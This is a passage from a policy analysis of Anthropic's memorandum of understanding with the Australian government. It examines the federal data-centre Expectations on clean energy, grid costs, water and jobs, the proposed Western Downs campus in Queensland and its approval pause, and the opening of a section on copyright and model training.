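The government released the APS AI Plan in November 2025. It covers the tools, training and rules that public servants need to use AI, and includes a government-run chat service and a chief AI officer in each agency. Clause 5.3 of the MOU, on supporting that plan, does not name an agency or a pilot. When the MOU was signed, Rintoul wrote in *Anthropic seals new multi-billion dollar deal with Albanese government* only that the partnership "could" increase public servants' use of AI.

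Anthropic also has a commercial interest here. Marketing-Interactive reported that the company was looking to build capacity in Australia partly to meet demand from government customers. An agency that takes Anthropic's advice on where to use AI should get a second opinion from someone who does not sell AI. The MOU rules out preferential treatment, so the agency must still buy through the normal process.

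A good pilot would start with a task whose results staff can check. If a department received 5,000 public submissions on a proposed law, officials could read a random 200, have Claude and a competing model summarise the same 200, and count the arguments each model missed. They should include the time spent checking the summaries when they work out the saving. The department would also have to settle how long Anthropic keeps the submissions, since the 30-day default may conflict with the department's rules.

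Federal agencies generally have to publish contracts worth AUD 10,000 or more on AusTender, the government's tender website, so purchases of Claude should appear there. Searching for Anthropic's name may miss some of them, because agencies can also get Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the notice may then name only the cloud company. A free trial may not appear, even though it can give Anthropic an advantage when the agency later decides what to buy. The surest way to find such trials is to ask each agency's chief AI officer which models its staff use, and on what terms.

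## The government's expectations for data centres and energy

Anthropic's firmest promise in the MOU, in clause 3.3, is to align its Australian operations with the Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026). The value of that clause therefore depends on a second short document, which has no numerical targets. The Expectations cover new and expanded data centres, including co-location sites, where several customers rent space in one building. They exclude small sites and those that a company runs on its own premises. If Anthropic rented space in an existing centre that was not expanding, the Expectations would probably not apply to the owner, whatever "operations" means in clause 3.3.

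### The five expectations

The government did not say how it would measure compliance, so the last column suggests what an official could ask for.

| Expectation | What developers should do | A measure of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National interest | Benefit the economy and local people, protect sensitive data, control access to the site | An outside security audit; a list of what changed after residents commented |
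| 2. Energy | Secure new clean generation or storage, pay a share of network costs, use power efficiently and flexibly | New clean power supplied in each hour, compared with power used in that hour |
| 3. Water | Use little, prefer non-drinking water, pay a share of infrastructure costs, report openly | Litres of drinking water used each month |
| 4. Jobs and skills | Create secure, well-paid jobs and train workers, including apprentices | Permanent local jobs a year after opening; apprentices who finish |
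| 5. Research and local capability | Give start-ups, researchers and charities computing on favourable terms; base engineers and researchers in Australia | Computing hours that outsiders used, and the discount they got |

A developer could satisfy the wording of each expectation and still miss its purpose. On the national interest, it could hold public meetings in every nearby town after settling the design, which would look like "open and constructive engagement" but give residents no say in it. It could also keep Australian data in Australia while its parent company remained subject to a foreign government's orders.

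The easiest way for a developer to disguise its water use is to report only efficiency. At one litre per kilowatt-hour, a centre drawing 100 megawatts (MW) all year would use about 876 million litres. A developer that halved that rate but built a centre three times as large could advertise the improvement while using 50% more water. Cooling systems that need less water often need more electricity, so officials should read the water and energy figures together.

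Job promises often combine permanent positions with construction work, which ends when the building opens. Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases*, the company's pledge to American consumers, separates the two. Anthropic expects its current projects to create thousands of construction jobs but only hundreds of permanent ones.

The fifth expectation is addressed to providers of large-scale computing, such as the big cloud companies. Anthropic buys much of its computing from such providers and could argue that the expectation applies to them instead. A provider could offer researchers a small discount at hours when its machines would otherwise be idle. Anthropic's API credits do not show that it meets the expectation, because they don't give anyone access to computing in an Australian data centre.

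### Firmed renewables and certificates

The energy expectation has the largest gap between what a developer could do cheaply and what the government wants. Suppose a data centre draws a steady 100 MW. It uses 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day, or 876,000 MWh a year. The developer could claim to run on clean power in several ways:

| What the developer arranges | New clean energy | Clean power from it at 8 pm |
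|---|---|---|
| 876,000 certificates from existing wind and solar farms | None | None |
| A new solar farm averaging 300 MW for eight hours a day | 2,400 MWh a day | None |
| The same solar farm with a 1,600 MWh battery | 2,400 MWh a day, less battery losses | 100 MW after a sunny day |

A certificate records that a generator somewhere produced one MWh of renewable electricity. If certificates cost A$10 each, the developer could cover a year's use for under A$9 million, but buying them from existing farms adds no power to the grid. Demand for certificates can encourage new farms if it pushes up the certificate price, though this effect is indirect and hard to check.

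Over a sunny day, the solar farm alone produces as much energy as the centre uses. In eight hours of sun it generates 2,400 MWh, while the centre uses 800 MWh. The other 1,600 MWh go to the grid, and the centre draws the same amount back over the remaining 16 hours, probably from coal, gas, hydro or wind. If the battery is added, it stores the surplus for the night, which is what "firmed" means, although a week of cloud would require more storage, some wind power or a backup plant.

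The second expectation is that developers secure "new and additional clean energy generation and/or storage to offset demand", which does not require the complete arrangement. "Additional" should rule out certificates from old wind or solar farms, as well as a contract with a new farm that its owner would have built anyway. An official could check this by asking whether the owner committed to building the farm before or after signing with the data centre. But "and/or storage" might allow a developer to build only a battery, which generates nothing, and "offset" doesn't specify whether generation must match demand every hour or only over a year.

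The Smart Energy Council, an industry body for solar and storage companies, describes a national proposal in *Data centres can support Australia's growing renewable energy ecosystem*. The proposal would combine certificates with a requirement for firming capacity, which would be a clear improvement on the current wording.

### Who pays for the grid

A large customer in Australia normally pays for the equipment that connects it to the grid, such as its own substation. When its demand also requires bigger lines elsewhere, the network company usually recovers the cost from all its customers over several decades. Households pay through both the fixed daily charge and the charge for each unit of electricity, as energyxai explains in *How exactly do data centres affect electricity prices?*

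Suppose a data centre requires A$200 million of upgrades to shared lines, which cost A$14 million a year to pay off. If the centre contributes A$6 million a year through its own network charges, other customers pay the remaining A$8 million, or A$8 each if there are a million of them. The sum is small, but it would grow with every new centre. But if the lines already have spare capacity, a new customer that pays network charges shares the existing costs, and other bills can fall.

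Under the Expectations, developers cover "their share" of these costs, but a developer and a network could disagree about how large that share is. Rule change requests summarised in *Who pays for the grid*, by the law firm Mallesons, would define the share more clearly. A data centre that connects to a local distribution network can create a need for upgrades to the high-voltage transmission lines that feed that network. Under the requests, the centre would pay for transmission upgrades that its demand made necessary or brought forward. The requests identify seven gaps in the electricity rules, and Mallesons expects the second request, which covers the three most complex gaps, to take longer than the first.

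A data centre's effect on wholesale prices matters as much as the power lines it needs. New demand can bring a more expensive power station into use, and that station then sets a higher price for everyone's electricity. If one very large centre raised the average price by A$1 per MWh on a grid that sells roughly 200 million MWh a year, customers would pay about A$200 million more each year.

### Anthropic's pledge

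Anthropic promised American consumers more on these costs than the Expectations require. It will pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, including any share consumers would otherwise pay. It will "work to" bring enough new power generation online to match its centres' needs. Until that generation is running, it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand has raised prices, and cover the increase. It is also investing in systems that reduce its centres' power use at peak times.

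The pledge has two gaps that matter for Australia. Anthropic makes these commitments directly only where it works with partners to develop data centres for its own use. Where it leases capacity in existing data centres, it is still "exploring further ways" to deal with its effect on prices. It also promised "net-new" power, which need not be clean, so a new gas plant would satisfy the American pledge but not the Australian government's second expectation.

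The evidence that the pledge covers Australia is the ministers' brief for the signing, in which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources described it as a commitment "to pay its share" of costs. That is weaker than the American text's commitment to pay for 100% of grid upgrades, though officials may have been summarising loosely. The brief does not mention the payments for higher prices.

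As far as is publicly known, Anthropic has not repeated the pledge to a Senate committee. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026) cited an unnamed source for the company's absence, and Stan (2026), in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI*, relayed a Reuters report that it had asked for another date. On 6 October Anthropic appeared before a separate joint committee of both houses. AAP's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) describes the company's submission to that committee as covering safety duties, defence and copyright, with nothing about electricity.

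Anthropic could remove the doubt by stating, in a published Australian version, whether it would pay all upgrade costs, whether the new power would be clean, and what it would do about leased space. Until then, an official would do best to rely on clause 3.3 for clean power and to ask Anthropic for written answers on upgrade costs and leased space before the company commits to a site.

### Forecasting infrastructure needs

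Under clause 4.1, the parties intend to forecast what frontier AI will need in Australia and the wider region, because electricity networks take longer to build than data centres. According to the United States Studies Centre's *By the numbers*, a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build and electricity networks take five to ten years. If work on both began in January 2027, the data centre could be ready by the end of 2028, but the network might not be ready until between 2032 and 2037.

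A useful forecast would give megawatts by region and year, with an estimate of how likely each project is to go ahead. It would also include how much of the load operators could pause when power is short. Training a model can often wait a few hours, but customers using Claude expect an answer immediately.

Planners can easily overestimate demand. If a company wants one 500 MW site and applies for a connection in three states, the applications add up to 1,500 MW. The government's statement that "non-genuine" proposals are unwelcome is aimed at this kind of problem. Anthropic could help by telling planners, in confidence, which of its possible sites are alternatives to each other.

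In July, The Greens' *Australia Cannot Become a Dumping Ground for Big AI* (2026) responded to reports that Anthropic planned to secure 1.4 gigawatts of Australian data centre capacity. At full load all year, that capacity would use about 12 million MWh. Data centres currently use about 2% of the electricity the grid supplies, or very roughly 4 million MWh, so Anthropic's reported plan could use around three times as much as all existing data centres combined. The public learned of the 1.4 gigawatt figure from press reports, and as of early December 2026 neither party appears to have published a forecast under clause 4.1.

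### How a non-binding expectation gains force

The main incentive in the Expectations is speed, since months of delay can be expensive for a company racing its competitors. The government will give priority to the proposals that align most closely with the Expectations, and energy-intensive ones that don't align closely will get no priority in federal assessments. HWL Ebsworth's *Australia’s new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag*, another law firm's summary, notes that the Expectations are not legally binding but will directly influence this order of priority.

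Priority helps only developers that need a federal decision. For instance, a project needs federal environmental approval only if it is likely to have a significant impact on something that federal law protects, such as a threatened species. A data centre on cleared farmland might not need it. The MOU gives Anthropic no advantage in getting priority, so the company has to qualify separately for each project, as would a competitor without an MOU.

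Foreign investment screening could give the government a stronger way to enforce its expectations. The Treasurer can block some foreign investments as contrary to the national interest, or approve them on binding conditions. A condition requiring a certain amount of new clean generation would make that expectation a legal duty. However, the Expectations do not mention screening, and the government has not publicly committed to using it this way. Anthropic could trigger screening by buying land or a company, but might not if it bought computing services from an Australian operator.

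State governments have the most direct control because they make most planning decisions and can attach conditions to permits. Federal ministers said they would work with the states to build the Expectations into state processes, mainly through the council of federal and state energy ministers. Treasury (2026) told Chalmers that the government was also working with states to speed up approvals and was reviewing the approval pathways for data centres. Faster approvals are compatible with the Expectations if developers bring complete plans, but if speed becomes the priority, officials will have less time to check whether a promised wind farm is additional.

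### Steps towards binding rules

Victoria has gone furthest. Its government announced a framework on 22 September that requires data centre operators to secure their own renewable supply, according to Enerdata's *Victoria state (Australia) tightens rules for data centre development* (2026). New South Wales published a consultation paper on data centres in March, and a committee of its parliament was due to report by the end of September.

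In July Albanese announced federal rules under which data centres would have to supply more power than they take. *Australia tells AI data centres to put back more power* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls these net-generator rules. MATR's *Australia to Require AI Data Centers to Fund Clean Energy by 2027* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying Australia would be the first country to bring these issues into one national framework. If the rules count generation over a whole year, the solar farm in the earlier example, which has no battery, would nearly pass even though it supplies nothing at night.

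Queensland and the Northern Territory both want to allow gas-fired power for data centres. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Australia's New Data Centers Must be Majority Renewable Powered, Says Minister* (2026) reported that on 5 August Chris Bowen, the federal energy minister, said the territory's plans to use its shale gas would conflict with the proposed national standards. Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026) reported that Albanese made concessions at a meeting with state and territory leaders later that month, and that Queensland and the territory claimed victory. The site Anthropic is considering is in Queensland, so its voluntary promise to use clean power could be stricter than the law there.

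A federal consultation paper followed in September. Hannam (2026), in *Massive loophole*, reported that the paper had raised doubts about whether the government would require renewable power and limit emissions and waste.

Changes to the national electricity rules may be more effective than a new statute because they bind companies across the eastern grid, including in Queensland, without a vote in the federal parliament. Hannam (2026) reports in *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off* that Bowen proposed a change in late October that could force data centres without enough firm power of their own to power down to help keep the grid stable. This would give developers a commercial reason to pay for a battery.

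Another set of changes concerns sudden faults. Clayton Utz's *Watts on the line* describes draft technical standards from March that would require large users to stay connected during a disturbance. This requirement is compatible with Bowen's proposal because grid operators can plan for a centre that reduces its load when told to, whereas losing hundreds of megawatts of demand without warning can make a fault worse.

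By early December, none of the federal proposals for new clean generation appears to have become law. The Smart Energy Council expected legislation in early 2027. Until then, clause 3.3 is Anthropic's main federal commitment on energy, and a developer outside Victoria that ignores the Expectations mostly risks delay.

### Objections and replies

The environmental objection is that data centres will keep gas and coal plants running longer. The Climate Council's *Submission to Senate Inquiry into AI and data centres* warns that by 2035 poorly managed growth could make the national grid 14% more polluting than it would otherwise be. Such growth could also raise wholesale power prices by as much as 26% in New South Wales and 23% in Victoria. The council wants "strong, enforceable requirements".

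Households have a related complaint about cost. Monash Energy Institute (2026) modelled a scenario in which data centres grow as forecast and cannot reduce their electricity use at peak times. Building and running the power system would cost an extra A$18.5 billion (9.1%) by 2050. By then, other customers would also be paying an extra A$6.1 billion a year for wholesale electricity, about 58% of the total increase in wholesale payments. The yearly figure is large because the higher market price applies to all electricity sold. Much of the extra money would go to power station owners.

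Both forecasts support enforcing the second expectation more than they support stopping construction. The institute assumed that data centres would draw their power from the shared grid, and notes that one with its own firm generation would add less to other people's costs. If developers did what the government asks, much of the projected harm should not happen. But both forecasts remain worrying while compliance is voluntary.

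The digital rights group EFA (2026) wants binding water and environmental law, and a veto for local councils. A veto would give residents real influence, which the first expectation doesn't, but it is a poor tool for managing the electricity grid because one council could accept a centre whose costs fell on the whole state. Binding limits on data centres' use of drinking water seem easier to justify. Maguire (2026) reports in *Australian Senate inquiry into AI, data centers taking submissions* that state-owned utilities told the New South Wales inquiry they expected data centres to use a lot of water and power.

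Some residents near the proposed Queensland site also distrust the companies themselves (Whiteman, 2026, *Anthropic taps a deep well of distrust*). Expectations that companies don't have to meet are unlikely to reduce that distrust.

The industry's main group, Data Centres Australia, welcomed the Senate inquiry as a chance to "dispel the misinformation around our sector". Charlton acknowledged in a Sydney speech that critics see "giant sheds full of computers" that use a lot of power and water and employ few people, while supporters see "the factories of a new age". The government argues in the Expectations that data centres support everyday services and research, and that Australian companies have already built them in partnership with local communities.

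The Smart Energy Council replies that large, steady customers can finance wind farms, solar farms and batteries that also serve everyone else. Its members would profit from such purchases, but the argument is sound where a long contract lets a developer borrow for a project it could not otherwise build. The council wants more data centres, but its *Submission* (2026) calls the current rules "non-binding and fragmented" and agrees with the critics that firmer rules are needed.

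The Senate inquiry could have tested these claims against the MOU. The Australian Senate's *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026) includes "existing and future deals" between the government and global AI companies in its terms of reference, and its report is due on 16 November.

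## The Western Downs data centre in Queensland

When Amodei signed the MOU, Anthropic was only "exploring investments" in Australian data centres. Within six months it had agreed to lease part of Western Downs Digital Park, a proposed campus about 250 km west of Brisbane that would be the largest data centre in Australia. The campus is the first project that can test Anthropic's promise to align with the Expectations. In early December 2026 it was still a proposal, and the Queensland government had told the local council to delay its decision on approval.

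### From exploring to a lease

Anthropic had also considered building much more capacity in New South Wales. According to the United States Studies Centre, emails inside the state government show that the company was interested in building up to 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres there, about three times the capacity of all the data centres now operating in Australia. Olivia Shen, who directs the centre's work on strategic technologies, told the ABC that Australia's land, renewable energy and stable democracy attracted American AI companies. Shen also thought that local opposition to data centres in the United States gave Anthropic a reason to build elsewhere. An expression of interest commits a company to very little, and no lease in New South Wales appears to have followed.

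The 1.4 GW that Anthropic was reportedly seeking in July is much closer to the Queensland project's planned computing load of 1.44 GW. The company may already have had this campus in mind, though it does not seem to have confirmed that. Press accounts had described copyright law as the main obstacle to such an investment.

David Crisafulli, the premier of Queensland, announced the deal on 16 September, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says* (2026). AAP's *Boom or bust?* (2026) described it as a deal with the state government and said Crisafulli had helped it along by meeting Anthropic in the United States. The lease is between private companies. Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Australian subsidiary agreed to rent the first stage from a consortium. Its members include the Singapore-based developer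 Zerra DC, the investment bank Macquarie Capital, and Australian Data Centres, which the property group Dexus controls. Zerra belongs to the investment firm AGP, according to Baxtel, a data centre directory.

The site is a 725-hectare cattle property near Dalby, with a feedlot for 24,000 animals. It is about 600 metres from the Braemar substation and close to several gas-fired power stations, in an area the council has set aside for heavy industry. Zerra's project company has applied to put up four data centre buildings over four to six years, and a temporary village for 1,500 construction workers.

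Press reports price the project at either A$14.5 billion or about A$32 billion. Real Estate Source's *Zerra files plans for $31b data centre campus* explains that the lower figure is the construction cost and the higher is the value of the completed campus. Computing equipment may account for most of the difference, since the chips in an AI data centre often cost more than the building.

### How much electricity it would use

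Published figures for the campus's power range from 1.44 to 3.24 GW. Most of the confusion comes from mixing up two designs for the campus, and from mixing up computing load with maximum demand. Computing load is the power the computers can draw. Maximum demand also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment.

Each building would have a computing load of 360 megawatts, so the four buildings in the application would total 1.44 gigawatts (GW). However, w.media's *Zerra plans 1.44GW, AUD 14.5bn data centre campus in Queensland* (2026) cites an engineering report in the same application that describes six buildings, with a computing load of 2.16 GW and a total demand of 3.24 gigavolt-amperes. A gigavolt-ampere measures the load that electrical equipment has to carry and is close to a gigawatt, so total demand in that design is about 1.5 times the computing load.

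The first building fits the same ratio. RenewMap, which tracks energy and data centre projects, lists it at 540 MW, and the plans include a substation of that size. Four such buildings would have a maximum demand of 2.16 GW. The 2.16 GW figure could therefore be either the computing load of six buildings or the maximum demand of four.

| Design | Computing load | Maximum demand |
|---|---|---|
| First building | 0.36 GW | 0.54 GW |
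| Four buildings, as in the application | 1.44 GW | 2.16 GW |
| Six buildings, as in the engineering report | 2.16 GW | 3.24 GW |

w.media asked a consultancy that had worked on the application whether the six-building design was a future expansion or a mistake, but had not received an answer by publication. Residents and officials need to know which it is, because grid equipment sized for six buildings would make it easier to add two more later.

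MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026) reports that the finished campus could use up to 47 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. As average power, that is:

**47 GWh ÷ 24 hours ≈ 1.96 GW**

This is 91% of the maximum demand of four buildings, so the estimate assumes that the campus runs near full load at all times. Queensland uses about 170 GWh a day, an average of 7.1 GW, so the campus would add about 28% to the state's consumption.

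In *Bowen test* (Hannam, 2026), analysts estimate that the campus could use up to a fifth of the state's grid power. The two estimates are compatible, because Queensland would use 217 GWh a day with the campus running, and the campus's 47 GWh is 22% of that. The analysts may instead have counted only the 1.44 GW of computing load, which is 20% of what the state uses now.

The 47 GWh figure is best read as a ceiling, and actual use would probably be lower. Australia's existing data centres have a combined capacity of about 1.6 GW but seem to use less than 0.5 GW on average. The campus would probably run closer to its limit than they do, because AI computers tend to be used more heavily than ordinary office servers.

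Anthropic has leased only the first stage. If that means one of the four buildings, its part would use up to 12 GWh a day, or 7% of Queensland's current electricity consumption. The 1.4 GW attributed to Anthropic in headlines is the capacity of the whole campus, about four times what the company has agreed to rent, although it could lease more later.

### The approvals so far

The project needs permission from several levels of government, and most of the decisions were still open in early December.

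| Date (2026) | Event | What it settled |
|---|---|---|
| August | Western Downs Regional Council has the application | Nothing yet |
| 11 November | Public submissions close | The public's formal chance to comment |
| 24 November | The National Environmental Protection Agency decides that the project needs no assessment under the main federal environmental law | The federal environmental question |
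| 27 November | Capital Brief reports an objection by QGC, Shell's Queensland gas business | Nothing, but the council has to consider it |
| 27 November | The state directs the council to hold its decision | No council decision before 2027 |
| 1 December | The mayor backs the pause; Zerra and Anthropic have also welcomed it | Nothing |

The federal agency found that the project was unlikely to have a significant impact on anything that federal law protects, so it had nothing to assess. Several news reports described this decision as an environmental approval, but it was narrower than that. Voltgrid News, citing the property news site Mingtiandi, notes that Zerra's referral to the agency did not address power demand, water use or emissions. Residents worry most about these subjects, and no federal body has yet ruled on them.

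Nearly everyone who wrote to the council was critical. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents* (2026) cites a filing made for Zerra that counted two submissions in support, one neutral, and 595 that opposed the project or asked for a delay. On 30 November, Voltgrid News reported a later count, in which 625 of 627 submissions objected or asked for a delay. Both counts combine objections with requests for delay, and people who object are more likely to write in than people who don't mind, so the submissions are poor evidence of how many residents oppose the campus. They do show that it has very few active supporters. A petition to the state against the project gathered 24,738 signatures.

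QGC, an energy company with operations nearby, objected and asked the council to withhold approval until Zerra guarantees that the campus will not affect gas operations. QGC also said it was willing to work with Zerra, and Shell said it did not oppose data centres in general. Zerra has a practical reason to settle the matter because most of the water it proposes to use for construction is processed water from nearby gas operations.

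Deputy Premier Jarrod Bleijie ordered the pause. AAP's *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026) reports that the direction appeared in the state's Government Gazette on Friday 27 November, although most press coverage came on 30 November. In the direction, Bleijie called the campus "a complex and significant project" and mentioned electricity supply and water security. The state wants time to weigh the project against the "state interest".

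AAP called the pause a 60-day freeze, which would end in late January. *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027* (Constantin, 2026) specifies 60 business days. Excluding public holidays, 60 business days from 30 November would end about 25 February 2027, or in March if the state also excludes a Christmas shutdown.

During the pause, the state plans to finish a framework for judging data centres. Constantin reports that it is also preparing rules that would give decisions on data centres to the state instead of the local council and require developers to show that local people support their projects. The state may "call in" the Western Downs application, which would take the decision away from the council, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. If Queensland adopts the community support rule, Zerra will have trouble meeting it with the submissions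 received so far.

The developers had planned to open the campus in stages from 2027. Construction usually takes 18 to 24 months, so if approval came in March 2027, the first stage would open in late 2028 at the earliest.

### Energy

The second expectation, that developers secure additional clean power, is the hardest for this project to meet. Zerra plans to take electricity from the national market, working with the Queensland government and Powerlink, the state-owned transmission company. It also notes that the region has about 5.4 GW of generation and storage. That makes the site convenient, but existing power stations are not additional, and some of the nearest burn gas or coal. Zerra has reportedly not ruled out building its own gas generation there.

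To run on solar power alone, the whole campus would need about 20 solar farms with batteries, each supplying a steady 100 MW. Anthropic's stage would need about five. Neither Zerra nor Anthropic appears to have announced a contract for a new wind or solar farm to supply the campus, so on the public evidence the project does not yet meet the energy expectation. But the lease is less than three months old, and developers often sign power contracts later than that, so it would be better to judge the project closer to the start of construction, before work begins.

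The Climate Council estimates that the campus would add 6.6 million tonnes of climate pollution a year. If the campus uses the estimated 47 GWh a day, or about 17 million megawatt-hours a year, that is 0.38 tonnes per megawatt-hour. This is about what an efficient gas plant emits and less than half of what a coal plant emits, so the estimate seems plausible. Emissions could be much higher if the campus caused Queensland's coal plants to run more, or much lower if Zerra paid for new renewables.

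The state is unlikely to insist on clean power. Crisafulli vowed to fight the federal push to make large data centres use renewable electricity, according to The New Daily's *State to defy federal govt on rules for data centres* (2026). After Albanese made concessions to the states in August, 4BC's *QLD secures energy win for data centers despite Canberra pushback* (2026) reported that state minister Dale Last presented the outcome as a win that let Queensland data centres use existing power sources. Under Queensland Treasury's *Queensland Energy Roadmap*, coal plants will keep running "for as long as needed". Before the August meeting, the federal government had planned to legislate national standards despite Queensland's refusal. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Australia is preparing to impose its data centre energy rules* that this would raise constitutional questions.

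Bleijie wants data centres to "help lower power prices", but adding more than a quarter to Queensland's demand without adding supply would tend to raise them. The state exports more electricity than it imports, so it has some to spare, but that spare power is most valuable on hot evenings, when a data centre also needs the most cooling.

Zerra has promised to pay the full cost of its grid connection, as large customers ordinarily do. Energex, which runs the local network around Brisbane, told Sunshine Coast News (2026) that its large customers already pay all of their dedicated connection costs. The campus would connect to Powerlink's transmission network, where the terms may differ. Zerra's promise does not clearly cover the cost of strengthening shared lines elsewhere.

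### Water

Of the expectations, the project probably does best on water, at least once it is running. Zerra plans to cool the buildings entirely with air and to reuse the liquid in its closed cooling loops. The infrastructure assessment puts daily use at 16.5 kilolitres (kL) for each completed building, or 66 kL for four. Zerra's website gives 21 kL for the first building, of which 8 kL would be recycled on site. The council has not assessed either figure, but both are small for a project of this size. If the feedlot's 24,000 cattle each drink 40 litres a day, they use 960 kL, more than ten times as much as the four buildings would.

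The campus would need more water each day during construction than in operation. Craze (2026), in *Zerra DC Files Plans for $32bn Data Centre Campus in Queensland’s West*, puts construction use at about 522 kL a day, including water for dust control. Each building then needs a further 26.9 million litres to fill and flush its cooling system. For four buildings, that is about 108 million litres, more than they would use in four years of operation. A developer that advertised only its operating figures would leave out the years of highest water use.

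Liza Balmain, a farmer who speaks for the group Save our Darling Downs, told AAP that a bigger local population would also need water, which the figures for the buildings leave out. Balmain said residents were relying on "assurances from the premier and the council". The concern is reasonable, because if 1,750 people moved to the district and each used 200 litres a day, they would need 350 kL a day, about five times what the four buildings would use. Balmain also noted that the region had had five good seasons and that an El Niño, which often brings drought to eastern Australia, was strengthening.

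Cooling with air instead of water uses more electricity, which is one reason the maximum demand is so far above the computing load. This may be a sensible trade-off in a dry region with a large substation next door, but it makes the energy expectation harder to meet.

### Jobs

The economic assessment in the application forecasts about 1,500 direct construction jobs and 1,400 permanent jobs on the site. Mayor Andrew Smith said the council was "being told 1000 jobs or more, permanently", and called that massive for the region. He also said the council could not approve or refuse a development based on the number of jobs it would create.

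The traffic forecast in the same application is hard to reconcile with 1,400 permanent jobs. According to w.media, the finished campus would generate about 120 vehicle movements a day: 86 by light vehicles, four by buses and 30 by heavy vehicles. A car that arrives and leaves makes two movements, so this means about 43 cars and two buses. With 50 people on each bus and one or two in each car, perhaps 150 to 200 people would come to work each day. Shift rosters would explain some of the difference, since not everyone works every day, and the forecast may cover only part of the campus. Otherwise, either the jobs figure is much too high or the traffic figure is much too low. The council or the state should ask Zerra to explain the difference.

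Another reason for caution is that Anthropic, in its American pledge, expects its data centre projects in the United States to create only hundreds of permanent jobs. In a joint statement issued after the pause, Zerra and Anthropic promised people in the Western Downs "skilled, long-term careers for the next generation close to home". A commitment to train a specific number of apprentices with a local provider would be easier to check.

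### Local people, security and research

The first expectation includes open engagement with local people. Zerra's representatives acknowledged in their filing that many submissions raised "reasonable matters" about water, power, noise, roads, housing and scale. A spokesperson told Reuters that people wanted "a greater say in how the project develops", and that the company would expand its engagement and report on the changes the public had asked for. That is a good response, but it came after the formal comment period had closed, and it should be judged by whether the design changes. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters at the time, which was a missed opportunity, since most of the headlines name the company.

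The residents' groups differ in what they want. Western Downs Says Pause wants governments to make rules before they approve the campus. Its spokesperson, Angela Prenzler, said there was "no current specific legislation at any level of government" to prevent or reduce the effects of such a project. The pause gives the group part of what it asked for. Some other objectors want no data centre at all, and better engagement is unlikely to satisfy them.

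The site fits the federal government's plans fairly well. The government has proposed keeping data centres away from homes, schools and prime farmland, and this one would replace a feedlot in an industrial zone. Security, also part of the first expectation, is harder to assess from outside. A Singapore-based company would develop a building for an American tenant. This is one reason for foreign investment officials to look closely at who controls the buildings and equipment, though it does not make the campus unsafe.

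There is almost nothing to assess on the fifth expectation, research and local capability, because no offer of computing time at the campus for Australian researchers or start-ups appears to be public. An offer would be easy to include in the plans now, for example by reserving a fixed share of the first building's capacity at a stated discount, but much harder to arrange once Anthropic's customers were using all of that capacity.

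### What the MOU can and cannot do here

The MOU gives Anthropic no right to build. The council is assessing the application under Queensland planning law, and the state can direct the council or take over the decision. The council, the state and Zerra did not sign the MOU. The federal government signed it, but its terms rule out preferential treatment, and no official is publicly known to have cited it as a reason to approve the project. The MOU also gives residents no enforceable protection, even if Anthropic moved into a data centre that ran mostly on coal power.

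The MOU is mainly useful because it lets federal officials question Anthropic about matters it has already agreed to answer for. Clause 3.3 appears to apply even if Anthropic argues that a rented building is Zerra's operation and not its own. Anthropic's Australian subsidiary signed the lease before construction, and the company is the campus's anchor tenant and defends the project in joint statements with the developer. The Expectations also apply directly to Zerra, as the developer of a new data centre. Anthropic's American energy pledge is less clear about this kind of arrangement, because a new building leased from a developer falls between the projects the pledge fully covers and the leased space it does not.

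As anchor tenant, Anthropic also has influence that no government could get from the MOU. A developer usually needs a large tenant to borrow money for a project like this. Anthropic could therefore make its tenancy conditional on Zerra contracting for new firmed renewables, and publish that condition. The terms of the lease are not public, so Anthropic may already have set this condition. If it has, it could easily say so, which would answer one of the main objections.

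The federal government has one strong source of leverage left, because the lease still needs approval from the Foreign Investment Review Board, which advises the Treasurer. The government could make approval conditional on new clean generation, at least for the stage that Anthropic is renting. That might start another dispute with Queensland, which has fought to keep such a requirement out of the national rules.

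If Anthropic and the government had published a forecast of infrastructure needs under clause 4.1 before September, Powerlink and the council would have known roughly how much capacity the company wanted and where, and residents would not have learned the scale of the project from a planning application. A forecast would still be useful, because three of the four buildings have no announced tenant and the six-building design remains unexplained.

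Officials in the industry department could ask Anthropic for a written account of how the first building would meet each expectation before the pause ends, without waiting for Queensland's decision. The account would cover the expected hourly electricity demand, the source of the power, the water needed for construction and the number of permanent jobs. Queensland is collecting much of the same information for its own decision, so preparing it for both governments would not be a great burden.

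## Copyright law and Anthropic's investment

Anthropic could use its building at Western Downs to train new models, run finished ones, or both. Australian copyright law is a much bigger obstacle to training models than to running them. Months before the lease, Treasury officials understood that the company's investment in Australia depended on how the government dealt with that law. The MOU does not mention copyright, but negotiating it brought Anthropic into regular contact with ministers who had a say in copyright policy. It is reasonable to ask whether the agreement helped the company gain influence.

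### Training a model and running one

To train a model, a developer copies very large numbers of books, articles, web pages and other works. Treasury officials told Chalmers that a developer doing this in Australia generally needs a licence, which is permission from the copyright owner, usually in return for payment. Each country's copyright law covers copying done within its borders, so Anthropic can train Claude in the United States under American law and sell it to Australians.

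Running a trained model, called inference, does not involve copying all those works again. A novel's copyright owner might still have a claim if Claude reproduced a substantial part of the novel for a user in Australia. Lawyers also disagree about whether a model stored on a server contains copies of the works it was trained on.

Anthropic planned to run Claude in Australia despite these risks. In its March announcement of the Sydney office, the company said it was exploring extra capacity in its partners' existing Australian data centres, because customers that have to keep their data in the country often asked for it. The announcement included no condition about copyright.

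The September lease is probably part of a similar plan. According to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026), Anthropic is likely to use the campus to run Claude, not train models, unless the law changes. Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed this. The same chips can often do both, so Anthropic could also train models there if the law changed.

### The refusal of an exception

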